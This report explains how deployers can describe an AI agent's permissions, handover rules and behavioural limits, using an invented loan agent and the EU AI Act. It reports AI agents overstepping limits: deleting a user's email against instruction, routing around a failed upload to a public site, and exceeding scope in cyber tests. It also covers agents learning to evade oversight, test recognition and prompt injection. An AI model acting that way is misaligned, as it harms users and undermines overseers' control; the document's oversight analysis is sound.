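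The envelope must therefore state constraints on effects that hold for any sequence of actions the agent takes. The single rule "No decision letter goes out unless three monthly statements are on file" applies to all 262,144 sequences, and a reader can check any run against it.

Some constraints have to apply to a whole run or period. Suppose an agent may issue refunds of up to 50 euros without approval. Over 100 orders, it could pay out 5,000 euros without exceeding that limit once. Because the limit doesn't restrict the total, the agent's permissions need a second rule, such as a maximum of 500 euros in refunds per day.

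Other harms come from combining permissions. An agent that may read bank statements and may send email can send someone's bank statements to a stranger, although each permission looks harmless alone. The envelope can rule this out by limiting where the data may go, for example by allowing information from a statement to reach only the applicant and the lender's staff. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents which found that current defences do not prevent agents from doing harm through permitted actions.

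This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. The United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* describes an agent that has to find an old email. The search fails, so the agent changes its script, which produces an error. It installs a missing component to fix the error, but the component conflicts with something else, and eventually the agent decides to reinstall the whole system. Each step is a reasonable response to the one before. A rule about effects, such as "the agent changes no installed software", would have stopped the run at the first installation.

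Permissions should narrow when agents call other agents. Under the World Economic Forum's rule, the called agent may do only what both agents have permission to do. Otherwise, an agent with no access to payments could still pay people by asking another agent to do it. The World Economic Forum also warns that agents can break a policy collectively even when each keeps to its own limits, so the envelope should cover the whole group.

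### Permissions enforced outside the model

A deployer who wants to stop an agent from deleting email can write "do not delete messages" in its instructions or give it read-only credentials. Nannini and colleagues do not regard the instruction as a security control, because the model may fail to follow it. An attacker can also hide contrary instructions in a document or email that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. With read-only credentials, the mail system rejects a request to delete a message no matter what the model writes.

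The two methods therefore justify different statements in an envelope. If the agent's credentials don't allow deletion, the deployer can write "the agent cannot delete messages" and prove it by showing the configuration. If the deployer relies on an instruction, it can only write that the agent has been told not to delete messages, and give evidence of how often it complies. The United Nations University describes how a security researcher at Meta reported that an agent handling her inbox began deleting messages and did not stop when she told it to. An envelope should not rest on an instruction when a mistake would be that hard to reverse.

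A statement that an agent cannot do something must be true of all its tools in combination. An agent without a delete function but with permission to run arbitrary code may still be able to delete files. Permissions can also change after someone writes the envelope. Nannini and colleagues recommend issuing credentials only for the action the agent is about to take and authorising each call individually, which also leaves less access available for later misuse.

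Software outside the model can count refunds, check recipients and block a letter when a document is missing, but it is much less able to judge whether a letter is misleadingly worded. An honest description of the agent's limits would therefore include, beside each constraint, whether software enforces it, staff check it afterwards, or it appears only in the agent's instructions.

### The World Economic Forum's template

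*AI Agents in Action* contains a form for such a description, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile. An organisation fills in one profile for each use of an agent, so the same software may have several. Developers supply the technical description, and the deploying organisation decides what the agent may do. The table lists the profile's seven sections with possible entries for the invented loan agent.

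| Section | What it records | Possible entry for the loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries, responsible owner | Handles consumer loan applications and may not change the lender's criteria. A named lending manager is the owner |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data, jurisdictions | Application system, credit bureau, applicant's bank, email. Financial data on the applicant and any joint account holder |
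| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with checkpoints | Permitted: read the form, query the bureau, request statements. Conditional: send a decision letter, only with three statements on file and an average outside 405 to 495 euros. Prohibited: pass on statement data |
| D. Controls and enforcement | How the limits work technically | The letter tool counts the statements, computes the average itself and blocks letters that fail the condition |
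| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests before release and before any extension of authority | Results on complete files, on files with a missing statement and on averages inside the band |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Signs of drift, incidents, versions | Share of cases referred, failed requests, every change of model, instructions or tools |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvals, review dates, triggers for a new review | Lending manager and risk owner. New review after any change to the model, the tools or the threshold |

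The condition in section C would have blocked the refusal on two separate grounds, since the agent had only two statements and 410 is inside the band. The entry in section D is just as important, because a wrong figure would pass the check if the letter tool accepted whatever average the model produced. Ordinary software should therefore calculate the average from the statements.

The World Economic Forum sets a completion test for each section of the form. Section C is complete only when every consequential event has a checkpoint and an approver. At the design stage, section D needs a technical enforcement point for every limit in section C, and no critical limit may depend solely on another AI system for its safety check. Before release, the team must also have tested that it can pause the agent, revoke its access and shut it down. The evidence in section E must belong to a specific version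 of the system, so the team cannot use tests of an earlier configuration to justify a new release.

The profile came out of working groups, workshops and interviews with practitioners, and the World Economic Forum offers no measurements of whether it prevents failures. Its main gap for explaining sequences of actions is that section C sorts actions one at a time. The guide mentions spending caps and rate limits, but whoever fills in the form has to add the rules on combinations of actions. The profile is also an internal document, so an applicant would need a much shorter account that describes the effects on her.

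### How an agent departs from its description

An envelope describes an agent as it was at the time of writing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 695 incidents and classifies 56 as accumulated behavioural drift, in which an agent moved away from its intended role or from what its user currently wanted. In 43 of these, the agent had carried something over from earlier exchanges. In 44 incidents, a permission had outlived the conditions it was granted under. A collection of incidents cannot show how common either problem is among agents in general, but putting an end date on each permission is an easy remedy for the second.

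Nannini and colleagues distinguish three ways an agent's behaviour can vary after its assessment. With *anticipated adaptation*, the agent chooses among documented tools, looks up documents or adjusts to information within a session. If the provider foresaw, tested and documented this, the agent is working as designed. With *continued learning*, the model itself changes, for instance when the provider trains it further on user conversations. With *emergent drift*, the agent uses tools in ways nobody anticipated, builds up memory that shifts its behaviour, or combines tools to do work outside its documented purpose.

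Emergent drift is the hardest kind to notice because it can occur when nobody has changed anything. *Agent Drift* (2026) stresses that it can happen without retraining. Agents write to a shared memory and later read from it, so one odd result can influence later ones and the effect can reinforce itself. A provider that monitors only new versions of its model would miss this drift.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

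Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change made after a system reaches the market or enters service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. First, the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements). Second, the change affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. If a deployer or another company made the change, that company becomes the provider.

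The initial assessment therefore determines whether a change counts as foreseen. If the provider never wrote down which tools the agent had, it cannot show that a new tool was foreseen. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial modifications if the provider specified them in advance and documented them. *Update Opacity* (2026) gives the example of periodic retraining within a predefined range of updates and performance shifts.

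In other cases, it is less clear whether a change counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European research centre on regulation, discusses a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying language model, and a personnel department that changes the scoring weights through a settings page. Either change could alter who gets a job interview, although the second involves no change to the code. CERRE reported in June 2026 that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification, and proposed that they list changes that do and do not qualify.

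*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes an example in which further training cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. That is a large shift in a behaviour that matters for safety, but Article 3(23) contains no numerical threshold, so someone still has to make a legal judgement about whether the article applies.

A system can also become riskier without being modified. In an example from CERRE, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's estimate. The vendor recalibrates the risk estimates under a plan it declared in advance, so the recalibration is probably not a substantial modification. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the monitoring system. An agent that relies on a credit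 bureau's scores faces the same risk whenever the bureau changes its formula.

### Restricting change in advance

Akhtyamov proposes letting an agent change only in ways that its provider can list beforehand. In his design for credit pipelines, the model stays fixed. An automatic process may edit the instructions, the tool-call logic and the combination of ready-made checks, but each edit must pass a test on past cases before it takes effect. To pass, the edit must reduce the type of error it targets by a statistically significant amount and turn no more than 0.5% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. The system logs the result whether or not the edit passes.

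Akhtyamov tested this on simulated alerts about customers, in which the legal rule for flagging a customer changed partway through. The process proposed 7,449 edits over 90 runs, and the gate admitted 144, none of which increased errors on a separate set of past cases. When he replaced the gate with a check for fewer visible errors, the check admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the process ended up missing more than 10% of the customers it should have flagged. This happened because analysts reviewed every flagged customer but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to stop flagging people.

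One rejected edit would have removed 287 false alarms and added only 4. It would also have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong, mostly by clearing customers who should have been flagged. A lender that judged its agent by the number of complaints could easily have accepted such an edit.

The test is limited. Neither the agent nor the process that proposed edits was a language model, and Akhtyamov himself calls the zero harmful admissions weak evidence, because the separate cases came from the same stream as those used by the gate. The gate was also too strict at times, blocking the correct repair in half the runs under the most severe of the structural rule changes. It offers no protection if an outside company updates the language model on its own servers, and many deployers get their model this way. Still, before release, a provider can put a fixed list of possible edits and a written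 rule for admitting them in its documentation, as Article 43(4) calls for.

### Why drift needs snapshots

An unchanged agent can give different answers to the same case, so a provider needs a way to tell drift from ordinary variation. Suppose an assessment finds that the loan agent refers 96% of borderline cases to a loan officer. In a test of 200 borderline cases, the expected number of referrals is 192, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 (√(200 × 0.96 × 0.04)). If a later test produces 190 referrals, that is within ordinary variation. If it produces 180, that is more than four standard deviations below the expected number and very unlikely to be due to chance.

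That calculation shows that something changed but not what. The model might be a new version, a tool might return data in another format, or the agent's memory might contain notes from earlier cases that make it more willing to decide alone. To find out, the provider has to restore the earlier state and change one element at a time. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to save versioned snapshots of the agent's tool list, memory and policies at set intervals. They also want providers to monitor behaviour against the results of the original assessment, set an automatic alert for when it moves too far from them, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change meets the test in Article 3(23).

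Snapshots of the tools and policies are easy to keep, since they are mostly text. Memory is harder to keep, because it may contain personal data that the deployer should not store indefinitely. If another company hosts the model, the deployer may be unable to save a copy. It can instead record which version it used, if the host discloses this, and regularly run a fixed set of test cases to catch unannounced updates.

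### Whether untraceable drift keeps an agent off the market

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market. A provider that cannot detect when its agent leaves the range covered by the conformity assessment cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, or that its monitoring works. They describe this as the current legal position and the requirements as already binding.

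The high-risk duties for credit agents do not apply until December 2027, so for now they do not prevent anyone from selling an agent that drifts. Agents already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, and it is doubtful whether drift counts as such a change, since nobody designed it.

The argument is much stronger for agents that reach the market later. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events relevant to identifying situations that may result in a substantial modification, and an agent can hardly do that if its drift leaves no trace. But a provider places an agent on the market before any drift has happened, so at that point the Act can rule out only agents that lack adequate means of detecting drift. How much detection is adequate will depend on standards that are still unfinished. Nannini and colleagues concede that researchers do not yet have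 mature methods for evaluating drift in systems of several agents, so a strict reading of their argument would exclude nearly all such systems from high-risk uses.

Most providers can instead build an agent whose behaviour is less likely to drift. The loan agent, for example, does not need to remember earlier applicants. If it starts each application with an empty memory, a fixed list of tools and a fixed version of the model, its provider can trace most of the remaining changes in its behaviour to outside services.

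According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), enforcement of the Act relies largely on reports made before a system reaches the market, and authorities may not learn from periodic updates how agents behave later. An agent could therefore stop complying without any authority finding out.

### Whether a detailed envelope helps attackers

A complete description of what the agent can and may do could help someone misuse it. A list of tools and connected systems shows an attacker what a successful prompt injection could reach, and a list of limits that exist only as instructions shows which ones an injection might override. Loan applicants could exploit the description too. If they know that the lender averages disposable income over three months and compares it with a threshold of 450 euros, they can ask a relative for a few well-timed transfers to raise the average.

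How much an attacker gains from learning an agent's limits depends on how the deployer enforces them. If an agent has read-only access to a mailbox, publishing that fact does not give the agent write access. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that the attacker knows everything except the key, and limits enforced outside the model can meet a similar standard. If a deployer is afraid to reveal a limit because people would then get round it, the limit probably needs better enforcement.

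Some details are still sensitive, including the exact names of internal systems, known but unfixed weaknesses and the patterns that trigger a fraud check. The usual solution is to disclose in tiers. Applicants would learn which kinds of decision the agent can make about them, what data it uses and when a person takes over. The provider would give the deployer the full list of tools, permissions and test results, and authorities would see everything. Article 74 of the Act already lets market surveillance authorities request documentation and, under certain conditions, source code.

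Tiered disclosure gives the least information to the people an agent can harm, and it lets a company label an embarrassing limit a security matter. A reasonable rule would let the company withhold a detail only if it can name the attack that disclosure would enable, and would require it to tell authorities what it has withheld. Companies currently disclose far too little. Nannini and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agent products in which fewer than 20% of developers disclose formal safety policies and fewer than 10% report external safety evaluations. The threshold of 450 euros is a harder case, since publishing it invites manipulation, but an applicant who does not know it cannot tell whether the lender applied its own rule to her.

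## Stating when the agent must hand over to a person

In the invented loan case, the lender had a written escalation boundary that sent any result within 10% of the 450-euro threshold to a loan officer. It specified when the agent had to hand over and to whom, but not what the officer would see, what the agent would do while it waited, or what would happen if no officer replied. A handover can fail at any of these points, so a disclosed boundary has to cover them all.

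### What the boundary has to contain

A fuller statement for the invented lender might read as follows.

> If average disposable income is between 405 and 495 euros, or if any of the three monthly statements is missing, the agent passes the application to the consumer loans desk with the statements, the calculation and a list of failed requests. It sends no decision by any route until an officer replies. If no officer replies within two working days, the case goes to the head of the desk and the applicant receives a message that the decision is late.

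The trigger for a handover should be something a second person can check afterwards. A rule such as "Complex cases go to a person" can't be checked this way, because nobody can show later whether a case was complex enough.

The person who takes over from the agent needs to meet the conditions that the AEPD's *Agentic artificial intelligence*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, sets for a reviewer: the authority to change the outcome, the skill to assess it, independence from pressure, and enough time for each decision.

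Reviewers approve far fewer forbidden requests when they have more information about what the agent is doing. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions on requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In the main example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds the attachment from raw invoice rows, but its request to send "report.csv" to an approved auditor looks harmless. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the next action approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. A second group also saw the exact inputs and approved 43.3%. A third also saw the original restriction and a full log, and approved 32.5%. A last group got the same facts as the log, plus a sentence connecting the earlier steps to the pending one, and approved 24.2%.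 Most of the drop came from giving reviewers more information, and the difference between the last two groups could be chance. Reviewers also took longer when they had more to read, with a median of 39 seconds per decision with the log and 16 with the short description.

For the loan officer, "410 euros, below threshold" would be the short description. "Average of two months, third request failed" is what she needs.

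The words "by any route" in the lender's statement cover an agent that works around an obstacle. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, the company's coding agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, and an automated check stopped the attempt.

For cases where the person does not reply, the World Economic Forum recommends time limits that match the speed at which the agent works. If an agent is waiting for approval to delete files, doing nothing is usually a safe default. Endless waiting harms a loan applicant, but with an automatic refusal after two days, an applicant could be refused just because the loan officer was on holiday. The invented statement therefore names a second recipient.

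### Choosing the trigger

| Trigger | Example | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Every decision letter | Easy to enforce and to explain | Treats trivial and serious cases alike |
| Amount | Purchases above 500 euros | Follows the possible loss | Ignores harm that has no price |
| Irreversibility | Permanent deletion | Puts review where later correction cannot help | Whether someone can undo an action may depend on the case |
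| Uncertainty | A missing or contradictory document | Catches weak evidence wherever the result falls | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Closeness to a threshold | 405 to 495 euros | Small errors matter most there | Misses large errors |

The AEPD recommends human approval for high-impact and irreversible actions, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice the median length. It also suggests letting users set their own limits on amounts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that approval prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that people don't have to treat every action of one type as equally risky.

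Uncertainty is the hardest handover trigger to define. The safest signs of it are missing documents and failed tool calls, which lie outside the model. If the system produces a risk score, the score's margin of error matters too. Sirkkavaara (2026) points out in *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, that a risk of 0.4 with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.45 means something different from a risk of 0.4 with a range of 0.15 to 0.85.

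The same reasoning applies to the loan, where the missing month could have put the average on either side of the threshold. Suppose another applicant's two known months average 390 euros and the missing one could plausibly be anywhere between 300 and 600. Her three-month average would then be between 360 and 460, so it could also fall on either side of the threshold. But because 390 is outside the 10% band, the agent would refuse her application without referring it to a person. A trigger based on missing statements would refer both applications.

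### What Article 14 leaves open

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will apply to credit agents from December 2027. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

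The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. They also need the power to disregard or reverse an output and to bring the system to a stop in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action beforehand. Disregarding an output implies review before the action, a stop button implies supervision during the run, and reversing an output implies review afterwards. The right mix depends on the risk assessment. The article fixes the order only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Exceptions are possible in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

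Review afterwards can also cover the system as a whole. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises, where the overseer checks only that the results keep to a defined level of parity, not the individual decisions. Such a check, done monthly, might reveal that the invented loan agent never refers anyone, but it would come too late for the refused applicant if she had already borrowed elsewhere.

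Sirkkavaara argues that agents need oversight of individual actions, because harmless calls can add up to a harmful sequence. In the same discussion, Wehrung objects that this could end with everything an agent does needing approval in advance, and that it distracts from the question of who gave the agent its permissions. Sirkkavaara, who promotes his own tool for this purpose, replies that software can score every action and send only the riskiest to a person. Article 14 permits that design but does not require it.

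It is less clear what makes oversight "effective". *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a clear standard for this as an unsolved problem. Melanie Fink, whose chapter on Article 14 Leiden University (2026) summarises, organises the requirements around the overseer's authority, her comprehension of the system and the environment she works in. (Data protection law has its own test of whether a person's involvement is meaningful, which a later section covers.)

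### The "rule of 2"

The AEPD offers the "rule of 2" as a simple minimum for deciding when an agent may act without a person. Under this rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes input nobody has vetted, it can reach sensitive information, and it acts automatically. The rule dates from 2021, when it was a security rule for web browsers, and several authors have since adapted it to agents.

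The AEPD's example is an agent that answers email. Anyone can write to it, so a message may contain an attack. If the agent can also read the user's files and reply on its own, an attacker may be able to have those files sent to him. The AEPD would allow three versions of this agent:

- It reads unvetted email and sensitive files, but a person supervises every action that has an effect.
- It reads sensitive files and acts alone, but only on information whose integrity and security the deployer can guarantee.
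- It reads unvetted email and acts alone, but has no access to sensitive or personal data.

The hypothetical loan agent breaks this rule even when it respects the 10% band. It reads a form that a stranger filled in, sees bank statements and sends most letters without an officer's approval. It needs sensitive data to assess credit. If officers approved every letter, 10,000 applications at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. The lender's best option is probably to secure the input by accepting only fixed fields from the form and taking the income figures directly from the bank.

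The AEPD calls the rule a starting point focused on cybersecurity. An agent with perfectly secure input can still make other mistakes, such as averaging two months and reporting the result as a three-month average.

### What a wider band costs

Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications a year. With the 10% band, the agent refers 1,200 of them to a person, and reviewing them takes 300 hours at 15 minutes each. With a 20% band, from 360 to 540 euros, the agent refers 2,300, and reviewing them takes 575 hours.

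Suppose also that the agent would decide 300 of the 10,000 applications wrongly, with 150 inside the narrow band, another 60 inside the wide band and 90 outside both. The narrow band would then miss 150 wrong decisions and the wide band 90. Officers would see a wrong decision every two hours on average during the 300 hours spent on the narrow band, but only every 4.6 hours during the 275 hours the wide band adds. Neither band helps if the agent calculates an average of 900 euros from another customer's statements and approves the loan.

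This assumes that the lender pays for the extra hours. If it widens the band but keeps 300 hours, each case gets less than eight minutes. Say officers with 15 minutes per case catch 80% of the wrong decisions they see, or 120 of 150. To match that with the wide band, they would have to catch 120 of 210, or 57%. If haste lowers their rate to 50%, they catch only 105, so the lender finds fewer errors despite nearly doubling its referrals.

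Approval becomes a habit because the agent is usually right. In the wide band, it is right in 2,090 of 2,300 cases, so an officer who confirms everything is right 91% of the time and may never hear about the 210 errors.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission to take an action but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the requests concern safe commands, so the 97% does not prove carelessness. Anthropic found stronger evidence of carelessness in an experiment with 1,053 hired testers. Once in each session, it replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

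Anthropic was defending its decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful. Because each tester faced only one dangerous command, those who saw it late may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Even so, a catch rate anywhere near 14% is far too low for a safeguard that other people depend on.

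Incident reports also suggest that user approval can be a weak safeguard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what it would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A deployer should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent deserves more authority.

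Approval rates don't capture supervision by people who step in during a run. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%, but they also interrupted more often. Cosmic, a software company, attributes both increases to experienced users moving from approving each action to monitoring the run and stepping in. These users were mostly monitoring their own work, whereas a loan applicant cannot interrupt the lender's agent.

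Letting users set their own rules for when an agent must ask them doesn't solve the problem either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for consequences such as spending money or deleting something, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, a person had approved 133.

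The World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers and testing them with cases whose correct answer is known. Each month, the hypothetical lender could give its officers a few files with a missing statement and count how often they notice.

### Who notices that the agent has reached the boundary

If the lender in the invented case put its referral rule in the model's instructions, nothing forced the agent to compare 410 with the band before it sent the letter. As with permissions, a rule in the software that sends letters would have worked whether or not the model made this comparison. A failure would also have been easier to explain, because an engineer can find a wrong limit in a configuration file, while there may be no comparable error to find when a model doesn't follow an instruction.

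Nannini and colleagues identify a risk that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, leads agents to evade oversight. For example, an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to avoid handing them over to a person, because a handover can stop it from finishing.

Software, however, applies only the triggers someone wrote down. A model may detect that an applicant's form and payslip name different employers, even though no rule covers employers. The lender can use both by having the software refer every case the rules require to a person and letting the model refer additional ones.

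A third option is a separate automated monitor. Claude Code uses a model for this, and after the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Such a monitor works much better than an instruction alone, but a deployer that relies on a monitor still cannot write that the agent "always" refers a case.

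### Why agents in teams raise fewer problems

A boundary can also fail because several agents share the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit that made this impossible, so the agents had to choose which goal to give up.

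With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the percentage of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 points lower than the percentage caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, so a good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another.

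Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, so they discovered its failures less often, and they were less likely to try to fix the failures they did discover. Across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 after the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The explanation fit the recommender less well.

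On the sepsis task, requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably close the gap. An escalation rule achieves nothing if no agent runs the check that would reveal the problem. Mutual reviews did not help reliably either, and a group chat helped only some models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may behave differently.

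If the invented lender split its work among agents, one might request statements, another calculate the average and a third write the letter. The third might have no record that a statement was missing. One agent, or the software that sends the letter, would have to check the whole file.

### Whether the overseer just takes the blame

Fink cautions against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions safer or fairer. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the human operator takes the blame when the system fails, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The post also cites Ben Green, who found that the evidence does not support human oversight policies. On this view, Article 14 may mainly create jobs for people who are blamed for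 failures they could not have prevented.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the diagnosis. They find that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, who lack the means to carry it, and that long use of automation erodes the skills they need. They propose making developers and deployers responsible for designing systems around the needs of overseers. Article 14 partly supports this, since it requires the provider to make effective oversight possible rather than just telling the overseer to be careful. Wehrung's point about permissions is another reply, because it means the first question after a failure goes to whoever gave the agent its authority.

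These replies settle who ought to be responsible, but they don't make people better at spotting errors. The objection is convincing where a company relies on one person to approve hundreds of similar actions. It is weaker where the agent must hand over only a narrow range of cases, and the person receiving them is well informed.

Suppose the invented agent had referred the application to an officer with the note "410 euros, below threshold" and given her eight minutes to decide. If she had confirmed the refusal, she would have had no way of knowing that a month's bank statement was missing. It would be fair to hold her responsible for the decision if the note had listed the failed request and she had had the time and authority to ask the bank for the statement.

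## Stating what the agent will not do

The hypothetical loan agent can send email, and applicants' payslips usually show an employer's address. Nothing in the software stops the agent from writing to an employer to check a salary, which would reveal that the employee is applying for a loan. If the lender states that its agent does not contact employers, it is describing a behavioural limit, which depends entirely on training or an instruction.

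An agent's configuration can prove that it lacks a permission, but a behavioural limit is a prediction about what the model will do in untried cases, so the evidence for it has to come from tests. If the agent is supposed to email only the applicant, the lender could turn that limit into a missing permission by making the email tool accept only the applicant's address. That wouldn't work for a rule such as "the agent does not encourage applicants to overstate their income", because the agent could break it in an email to the applicant.

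A useful disclosure includes the limit, how it is enforced, the test conditions and the observed failure rate. For the fictional lender, it might read as follows.

> The agent does not contact an applicant's employer, although its email tool would allow it to. This limit depends on an instruction and the model's training, and no software enforces it. The agent contacted no employer in 300 test runs, each with a different application. In 100 of these runs, the income on the payslip was illegible, so contacting the employer would have been useful. We tested one agent working alone, with no memory of earlier cases.

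### What 300 clean runs can show

If an agent breaks a limit in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

After 300 clean runs, the true rate of messages to employers could still be as high as about 1%. (A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of runs.) The invented lender receives 50,000 applications in five years, at 10,000 a year, so a 1% rate would mean about 500 messages over that period. The real number may be zero, but the test can't show that. To lower the bound to 5 messages in 50,000 applications, the lender would need about 30,000 clean runs.

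The bound is also looser for the cases that matter most. If an illegible payslip is the only thing that might lead the agent to contact an employer, just 100 of the 300 runs tested the limit, and the rate in such cases could be as high as 3%.

Repeated runs on the same few files provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different files. Suppose the lender had used 15 files and run each 20 times. An agent that keeps to the limit once on a file will probably do so again, so runs on the same file are correlated. A standard correction divides the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per file and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 29 independent runs, and the bound rises to roughly 10%.

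When violations occur, the disclosure should give both the number of violations and the number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does this for tests in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off, so the figure does not apply to those models.

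*Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (News, 2026) relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of problematic episodes. These included failed attempts and some episodes from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Nobody can calculate a rate from this count without knowing how many runs the episodes came from.

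The denominator of a violation rate should count only runs in which the agent had an opportunity to break the limit. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents involving six runs out of 141,006, or about one run in 23,500 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Dividing four incidents by 481 million would make the rate look too low, because the first stage of the search found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million transcripts. In most of the others, the model probably had no way to reach an outside system.

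### From a rate per step to a rate per run

A provider may report compliance per step, which can look much better than compliance per run. If an agent keeps to a limit in 99.5% of steps and the steps are independent, it would keep to the limit throughout about 82% of 40-step runs (0.995⁴⁰) and violate it at least once in the other 18%.

Steps in a run are rarely independent, so if 99.5% of steps stay within the limit, anywhere from 80% to 99.5% of 40-step runs could have no violations. The figure is 80% if no run contains more than one violation, since 40 × 0.5% = 20% of runs then have one. It is 99.5% if an agent that breaks the limit does so at every step of that run, since all the violations then fall in 0.5% of runs.

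Violations probably cluster in runs where something has gone wrong. Suppose they happen only in the 5% of runs where a document is missing. The average is 0.2 violations per run across all runs (40 × 0.005), but 4 in the affected runs. If the bank's connection fails twice as often in use as it did in testing, the number of violations doubles, even though the agent has not changed. A provider should therefore report the share of runs with at least one violation, with a separate figure for runs in which a tool failed.

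### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations are valid only if the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and this can change what they do. According to the system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of tests for blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes because the model often said that the scenarios looked like tests. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised them when it did not say so.

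Even without this problem, the tests would have been weak evidence about other situations, because they consisted of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If all variants of a scenario had the same outcome, finding no failures in three scenarios would rule out only failure rates above 63%.

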